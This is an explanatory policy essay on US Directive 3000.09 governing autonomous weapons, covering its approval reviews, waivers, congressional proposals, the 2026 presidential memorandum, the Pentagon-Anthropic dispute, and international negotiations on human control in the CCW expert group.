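The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator, and it explains how officials may approve such a weapon. It therefore does not require a human in the loop, meaning an operator who approves every engagement. Many people believe that it does, and press accounts encourage the belief, as when an article in Small Wars Journal (2026) says that the directive "requires human oversight".

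The directive doesn't require a human on the loop either. Operator-supervised weapons are only one kind of autonomous weapon it covers, though some of them are easier to get approved. Before development begins, officials must check that the design lets people exercise judgement in the weapon's "planning and employment processes", so a commander can exercise judgement in planning by setting the target class, the area and the hours. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, reads the phrase in much the same way. It says people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually.

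The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of such a weapon to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. In the radar mission, that covers the commander who approves the launch, the officer who runs the mission and the crew who load the settings. The services must train operators in what the weapon can and cannot do. Combatant commanders must use the weapon in ways consistent with its design, its testing and the approval already given to that type of weapon.

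The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or obtain more input from an operator. A munition that has lost contact cannot obtain input, so it must stop searching at 16:00 even if it still has fuel. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so it does little to prevent a commander from choosing to search too large an area for too long.

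### Who signs, and when

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, from three officials each time.

| Official | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy | Yes | Yes |
| Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Yes | Yes |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Yes | No |
| Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | No | Yes |

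Fielding means putting the weapon into operational use, so tests, exercises and experiments do not count. At the first review, the officials mostly examine plans: whether the design allows for human judgement, how it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and how the armed forces will test the weapon. At the second, they need evidence that operators can understand the controls, that the weapon performs under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Lawyers carry out a preliminary legal review for the first and must complete it by the second.

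The approval covers only what the officials examined. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. If engineers gave the radar munition a camera and a library of images of military lorries, the approval for the radar version would not cover it.

The Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review, though they still go through ordinary procurement:

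- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, as long as they have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

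The second exemption covers the automatic modes that ships have long used against missiles. A loitering munition that can either strike a marked truck or search for trucks by itself needs the senior review, because one of its modes is autonomous. The CCW expert group's characterisation is less clear about such munitions.

Both exemptions for supervised weapons cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, so a base could not use them for a gun that targets people climbing the fence. But equipment often has people in it. A supervised gun that defends an uncrewed patrol boat by firing on approaching speedboats seems to fit the third exemption, which, unlike the second, does not require the attack to be fast or massive. Such a gun deserves closer review than ordinary procurement may give it, because it would risk the lives of fishermen to protect a boat with nobody aboard.

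The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion probably leaves out software such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system and should be regulated as one. There is a good case for this after Minab, since a bad recommendation can kill as many people as a bad munition. But it is hard to decide which software to include, because a map database also helps to select targets. A rule could reasonably cover software that ranks or proposes targets, and leave databases to ordinary quality checks.

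### Waivers and Congress

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the reviews. A waiver can remove both rounds of signatures, but the people who use the weapon keep their duties, and nobody can waive the law of war. A separate part of the directive also still requires the armed service to have the weapon's legality reviewed.

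Congress has since required the defence secretary to notify its defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The requirement is in section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces. The secretary must give the reasons, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified, but it may have a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the reports that Congress already receives on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

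Notification lets legislators ask questions but doesn't let them block a waiver. If the deputy secretary waived the reviews on 1 March, units could launch the munitions on 10 March and Congress might first hear of the waiver on 31 March. Weapons in the exempt categories need no waiver, so section 1061 does not require a notice about them.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. It ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that.

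It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. On 24 July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still treated it as pending and argued for revising the definitions without rewriting them. NSPM-11 did not repeal the 2023 text, so it remains the rule until a new version replaces it.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the updated directive might contain. It calls for agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment while making sure that their AI is reliable and controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. The updated directive is supposed to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". NSPM-11 defines that chain as a succession of individuals, which on a natural reading excludes machines. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum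 Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the revision might radically change the American approach. The memorandum does not require such a change, though it also does not require the directive to keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

A deputy defence secretary approved the 2023 directive, and a successor can replace it without asking Congress. Some senators therefore want to put its main rules into law, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would do so (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft would make the existing review process a legal requirement. Designers would have to provide for supervision by operators, a way to intervene or end an attack, and records of how the system selected its targets. The draft would also set up a repository of failures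 and near misses, and forbid the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The Senate draft's requirement for supervision and intervention would go further than the 2023 directive. A munition designed to hunt for radars under heavy jamming, with no data link, can be approved under the directive if its limits are strict enough, but it would be hard to justify under the Senate draft.

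The House of Representatives' draft contained no comparable rules on human oversight, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from both chambers' bills, so the wording Congress votes on may differ from the Senate's June draft.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

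On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would be the American military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It does not exist yet because a new combatant command needs authority from Congress.

For now there is only a team called Project Agincourt, whose two leaders report directly to Hegseth. Vincent (2026) obtained their plan of 30 November and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach its initial capability by 1 October. According to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come. He could lend the project some of his own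 powers, but not powers that only Congress can grant.

American combatant commanders receive their orders from the president through the defence secretary. The new commander would therefore report directly to Hegseth, as the head of Central Command does, and would have no authority over other combatant commanders. The approved mission is mostly to build and sustain uncrewed forces. The similar command in the Senate's draft would train forces, develop doctrine and take part in operations through other commands. If Congress adopts that model, a commander in the Middle East who uses munitions to attack radars will still get the authority to release them from Central Command, while the new headquarters supplies the munitions and trains the crews.

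In a speech quoted in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth said he wants the command to "fuse procurement with operations". Corn's proposal to hold procurement officials liable fails partly because they are so far from the fighting, and bringing procurement and operations together could help with that. But a headquarters that buys a weapon, writes its doctrine and wants it to succeed is a poor judge of whether it is ready. Under the 2023 directive, the decision to field the weapon would stay with the three officials in Washington, which is a good reason to keep that rule in the revision.

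### Britain, Australia and China

The British Ministry of Defence's policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. Britain opposes weapons that would operate without such involvement at any point in their life cycle. The British requirement is about as flexible as the American one, and the radar mission could satisfy either. However, the British policy requires human involvement, while the American directive requires a design that lets people use their judgement.

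Britain is bound by Article 36, and military lawyers carry out the reviews it requires. But Britain has not published an equivalent of the American list of signatures and exemptions for autonomous weapons. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt an operational definition of these weapons, and the government declined. Without a definition, outsiders cannot easily tell which British weapons would count as autonomous.

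In a 2019 paper for the CCW expert group, Australia described its approach as a "system of control". Control begins with the law and the weapon's design, and continues through testing, training and certification. It then covers the choice of weapon for an operation, the limits on its use and the rules of engagement. Afterwards, the force evaluates what happened. Because control is spread across these stages, a commander need not watch every strike if the earlier stages were sound.

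This layered approach reflects how armed forces limit weapons more accurately than the debate over whether a human is "in the loop" does. Its later stages rely on earlier ones, however, which is a weakness. If a manufacturer hides that a weapon failed three times in the rain, the trainers, the certifying officer and the commander will all work from the same false report, and several layers of control will give hardly more protection than one. Australia would need at least one later stage that does not depend on the manufacturer's data, such as a field trial by the unit itself.

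China has published diplomatic papers, but nothing comparable to the American directive that names the officials who must approve a weapon. In a 2018 paper for the same expert group, China described lethal autonomous weapons by five features, among them that people cannot intervene at any stage of the task and cannot stop the weapon once it has started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons of this sort and regulating "acceptable" ones, which people can suspend at any time. The radar munitions would probably be acceptable with a working data link, but it is less clear how China would classify them once the enemy had jammed it. The papers do not show who in the Chinese armed forces decides whether a weapon is acceptable.

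### Whether a supplier may limit what commanders delegate

Armed forces increasingly depend on AI models that private companies develop and keep updating. Early in 2026 this led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and gave the company an ultimatum. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers the dispute. The law named in the title, correctly called the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets the government require companies to put its orders first.

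Anthropic refused on 26 February. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove vital to national defence. But he argued that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon replied that it had no wish to use AI in weapons without human involvement, and that no company could dictate how it made operational decisions. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation. The rulings concerned the government's treatment of the company and did not settle who may limit the military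 use of a model.

NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year.

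The government's best argument is that a supplier has no authority over an attack and so should not be able to stop it. Voters can remove a president, and a president can remove a general, but neither can remove a company's chief executive. If an engineer at the supplier could switch off the six munitions at 14:40, the commander could not plan around him. Even an engineer with good reasons should not have that power. If he discovers that the software mistakes weather radars for enemy ones, he should warn the commander at once so that the commander can stop the attack.

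A term in a contract is different, because the government knows about it before signing and can buy another model if it thinks the term unwise. Nobody thinks a firm that makes only unarmed drones has usurped a general's authority. If the Pentagon accepts a model on the condition that it not be used to run fully autonomous weapons, the armed forces can make that condition an order and pass it down the chain of command. A commander who breaks that order answers to his superiors, and the company's remedy is against the government.

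A company may also build limits into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. The chain of command has to adopt such a refusal, as it does the threshold in McFarland's example, so the memorandum is right to require that suppliers make no material changes in secret.

A supplier therefore has no right to limit what commanders delegate, but it may decide what it sells, and it must report what its product does badly. The Pentagon's threats could discourage such reports, because some companies will keep quiet if they expect to lose all government business for saying that a model is unfit for some purpose. The officials who approve a weapon need that information. The Pentagon can reply that its own tests will find the faults, but rare errors take thousands of trials to find, and the supplier may already know of them.

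Anthropic had a further reason to want the exclusion in its contract. A contract that permits "any lawful use" is only as restrictive as the law, and much of what restrains American autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite. Congress, unlike a supplier, can change that. The Senate's June draft would have prohibited lethal force by AI or autonomous technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The directive uses the same words, so even under that law the Pentagon could argue that a commander who set the target class, the box and the two hours had already exercised enough judgement.

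## What states have agreed about human command

No treaty specifies who must authorise an autonomous weapon or how closely people must control it, so the Pentagon can rewrite its directive without consulting other governments. Since 2019, though, states have repeatedly agreed that such weapons must operate within a responsible human chain of command. They have agreed on much less about what the people in that chain must be able to do.

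### The 2019 principles and the 2023 declaration

The parties to the CCW set up the expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2019 the group had adopted eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed. One calls for ensuring accountability, including by operating these weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

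That principle uses the chain of command to establish who is answerable. A state could satisfy it by recording which commander launched the six munitions against the radars, even if nobody could call them back. One of the group's chairs later listed a more demanding version as a possible basis for consensus. According to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, this version requires operators and commanders to apply IHL through the chain of command. They would therefore have duties before an attack as well as being accountable after it.

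The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and revised it that November. It covers all military AI, so it applies to targeting software such as Maven as well as to weapons. States that endorse it accept that they should use AI in military operations "within a responsible human chain of command and control". They also agree to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to build in safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This safeguard is meant for malfunctions, and would not clearly cover a munition that works as intended while refugees walk into its search area.

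More than fifty states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States left that provision out of the November version.

### The draft of December 2025

From 2024 the expert group worked on a "rolling text", which its chair revised after each round of talks. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 mentions the chain of command mainly in its passages on control and accountability. On control, it provides that states should ensure that the weapons operate under "a responsible chain of command and control", with a human assessing the legal obligations and with due regard for ethical considerations. On accountability, it provides that states must ensure that individuals are accountable, including by using a responsible chain of "human command and control".

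In a March statement to the group, the campaign organisation Stop Killer Robots (2026) stressed that chains of command "will and must always be human", and that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapons. The second point matters more, because no state was proposing to give a machine a place in the chain of command.

The draft was also firmer about accountability than about control. States *must* ensure that somebody is accountable for a weapon, but they *should* take the measures that keep it under control and give that person the means to prevent a bad strike.

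### What the final session removed

The group's last session began on 31 August 2026. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, lists a draft report of 7 July, a revision of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group formally adopted the report on 4 September, although by Human Rights Watch's account the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. (The chair had "stopped the clock".)

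Several provisions from the earlier drafts did not survive:

| Provision in earlier drafts | What happened to it | Who wanted to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| States refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | The chair deleted it on 3 September | Austria, Brazil, Belgium |
| Only military objectives by nature as targets | Gone by the July draft | ICRC |
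| Due regard for ethical considerations | Deleted | Human Rights Watch |
| Rules apply to design and development as well as use | References deleted | Human Rights Watch |
| Compliance with international law, "in particular IHL" | Narrowed | Panama, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Colombia |
| Predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable systems | References deleted | ICRC, Human Rights Watch |

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that he had removed the provision on manufacture and transfer because he could not find a suitable verb for it. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. The deletion leaves a gap in the rules on command, which apply to the use of a weapon but not to its manufacture or transfer. A state could build or export a weapon that no commander could lawfully launch,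 with only the provisions on legal review to prevent it.

It is less clear how much states lost by narrowing the reference to international law. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text covers only IHL. A few days later, the chair described it as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is close to wording the United States had proposed. Norway's delegate had preferred the broader phrase but read the American wording as including human rights law where it applies in war. On either account, the text has little bearing on a police force that buys the same weapon to guard a border in peacetime.

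Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes a similar accusation from Stop Killer Robots. Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought up fundamental changes at the last minute. The public debate shows that Israel wanted some of the same changes. Its delegate asked to remove the references to legal and ethical assessment from the paragraph on the chain of command, where he found them confusing.

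### "Control and human judgment"

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". During the final session the chair reversed the order to "control and human judgment", and he kept it when he presented the finished report.

According to the United Nations transcript, Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could imply that a person had to keep controlling the weapon while it operated. Britain also supported it, arguing that human control is only one of the controls an armed force needs. Norway was very sceptical of the reversal but would consider it if the whole package kept the essence of human control. Pakistan warned that if only "judgment" is described as human, readers might conclude that a machine could control itself.

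For an ordinary limit, such as the edge of the box in the radar mission, the two phrases probably mean the same in practice, because an officer drew the edge that the munition enforces. They could differ if an armed force used a second program to watch the munitions and abort bad strikes. A government might call that program "control" under the new wording, but under the old wording the government would have had to identify a person.

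States argued longer about when people must exercise their judgement. One of the chair's proposals would have let people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the anticipated effects of the attack would comply with IHL. Norway objected that a single decision before launch could then be enough, even though the duty of constant care may require a commander to think again when circumstances change. Pakistan thought that the determination could become a substitute for control. Israel objected that the phrase might instead require a human decision about every use. It wanted the paragraph to require a lawful result without prescribing the method.

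If the commander of the radar mission carefully checks what is in the box before launching at 14:00, he has made the determination described in the chair's proposal. When the refugees arrive at 14:40 and the link is down, Norway would ask whether he can still act on a new judgement, while Israel would ask whether the strikes turn out to be lawful.

### Mission parameters, deactivation and accountability

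The December draft barred significant changes to mission parameters without human intervention. The revision of 3 September barred "material" changes instead. Nobody defined the word, so states can disagree about whether a munition that extends its search by 500 metres has made a material change.

The losses that Human Rights Watch lists do not include the December draft's provision on deactivation, which a weapon could satisfy even if nobody could recall it. But states disagreed about the status of all the measures of control. The ICRC told the meeting that every measure was necessary. It added that the measures set no maximum area or duration, and that two of them required only that users *can* do certain things. Israel, the United States and South Korea regarded the measures as examples to use where appropriate, and Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations. If the measures are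 only examples, a state can leave out deactivation and cite a short mission instead.

The passage on accountability contained some of the strongest language in the December draft. It required states to suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction and to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. On 3 September the chair said that he had amended two paragraphs near the end, apparently these, to allow for differences in national obligations, and had reduced one to its essence so that it would not interfere in internal matters. Even the December wording required only an internal investigation, not a public one, so the American inquiry into the Minab school strike, still unpublished in late November, might have satisfied it.

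The revised draft still refers to the chain of command. Armenia welcomed this, and the chair seems to have given the term its own sub-paragraph. It was easy to keep because armed forces already have chains of command, so it requires almost no change from them. The term does not specify what rank may release an autonomous weapon, how long a launch order remains valid or whether anyone must be able to revoke it. A commander could send munitions out for two hours or two weeks and still be acting within a chain of command.

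### Turkey's reading

A few hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate explained how her government understood the text. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey reads the paragraph on mission parameters as permitting autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has already authorised. It also understands that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use.

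Nobody asked to speak when the chair invited further comments. That doesn't make Turkey's statement an agreed interpretation, but its point about constant control was hardly controversial. Even Norway and Pakistan, which wanted stronger wording, had supported a sentence to the same effect. The ICRC had told the meeting that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. In its view, people must control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a particular attack.

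The disagreement is therefore about what people must be able to do when they are not in constant control. On Turkey's reading, it is enough that a person has authorised the parameters. The ICRC would also ask whether that person could anticipate and limit the effects of each attack.

"Self-protection" needs more care than "navigation", because an uncrewed patrol boat that fires on approaching speedboats may kill fishermen. Turkey's wording covers such fire only if a commander authorised firing in self-protection beforehand, and the commander would have needed to consider who else uses those waters.

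### Why the United States rejects "human control"

American delegates have long argued that people must remain responsible for the use of force, but that no single standard of control suits every weapon. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

The article sets out three American arguments. The first is that international humanitarian law already requires human judgement where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precautions. The second is that fixed standards would hold back American forces against enemies who ignore those standards. The third is that commanders, operators and legal advisers are already accountable throughout a weapon's life. The article also notes that a system shooting down drones under heavy attack may need less human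 input at the time than a loitering munition in a city.

That example is sound, but it does not count against the December draft, which asked for control appropriate to the context and set no numerical limits. A navy could have met that requirement with a captain's standing rules for missile defence. The more serious American concern is probably that the word "control", unlike "good faith" and "care", would oblige commanders to keep some power over a weapon after launch.

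The Lieber Institute article also questions whether flexible judgement can survive a long war. It cites the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza and argues that the American standard could become a formality without minimum review procedures, more understandable systems, and stricter control of riskier functions.

### Russia, Austria and the campaigners

Russia accepts the term "human control", which the United States rejects. At a preparatory meeting the week after the adoption, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called human control important for complying with IHL. But he said each state should decide on the forms and methods of that control, and he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. This position commits Russia to very little. The American position at least comes with a published directive, which outsiders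 can compare with what American forces do.

Austria told the same meeting that the report fell well below its expectations, but it still wanted the agreed elements to be the basis for negotiating a protocol. It argued that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the issues the group had left open. Human Rights Watch had urged states at the start of the session to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and it considered even the weakened text a sufficient basis for a treaty.

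By its count, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, a majority of about 55%. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single determined opponent can block a proposal that the other 127 support.

### The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people

In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC asked states to prohibit any autonomous weapon that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty. The ban would cover the use of a weapon as well as its design, so a commander could not set a munition built to find vehicles to find the people getting out of them. The radar munitions would remain lawful, because their profile describes radio signals.

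Besides the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers, the ICRC fears the use of such weapons outside war. Police forces might acquire them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and matching a person to a stored target profile cannot establish that. Armed groups and criminals might also obtain or modify them. These are good reasons to ban the weapons rather than only regulate their use, because an insurgent group or a gang will not respect a rule about its commander's judgement.

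Human Rights Watch says the restrictions in the final September text apply to systems that cannot comply with the law. These restrictions are much narrower than the ICRC's ban. A government that believes its weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian could field it under the September text, but the ICRC's wording would forbid the weapon however well it performed.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

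The expert group recommended to the convention's Review Conference that the parties endorse the agreed elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion, while Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

The parties gave the group two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold reports. The group's previous task was to formulate *elements* of an instrument, so it is now a step closer to drafting one. But the parties left open whether the instrument will be a protocol that binds the states that join it or another declaration. Delegates must therefore argue over words such as "control" and "material" without knowing whether they will become law. Some may accept stronger wording because they expect it to stay voluntary,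 then resist when others try to make it binding.

### What Washington and Beijing said

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) No written statement released after the talks records that agreement.

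Without a text, nobody can tell whether "involved" means approving each strike or setting the target class the day before. The word covers both the officers who approved Maven's targets in Iran and the commander who launches the radar munitions. A promise that already fits everything both armed forces do would restrain neither. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House published in its account of their meeting.

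### Which of these texts bind anyone

None of these texts creates a legal obligation. The 2019 principles and the 2023 declaration are political commitments. The December draft was provisional by its own terms, since no part of it had consensus until all of it did. The September report contains the word "must", but Turkey stated for the record that paragraphs using it only reflect obligations each state already has. Turkey also denied that accepting these paragraphs shows them to be customary law, which is one way an agreed text can gain legal force over time. The Lieber Institute, introducing an article on the report, concludes that the report does little more than restate existing IHL. The Review Conference's decision sets the expert group's task and places no limits on weapons.

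If the group produces a protocol, it will enter into force six months after twenty states have consented to it and will bind only the states that consent. Russia and the United States could let it pass by consensus and then not join.

States have not yet agreed binding rules on command specifically for autonomous weapons, so commanders are bound by the older rules of international humanitarian law (IHL) on responsible command and precautions in attack. A commander who launches munitions that he cannot recall if refugees appear may have broken those rules by launching them.
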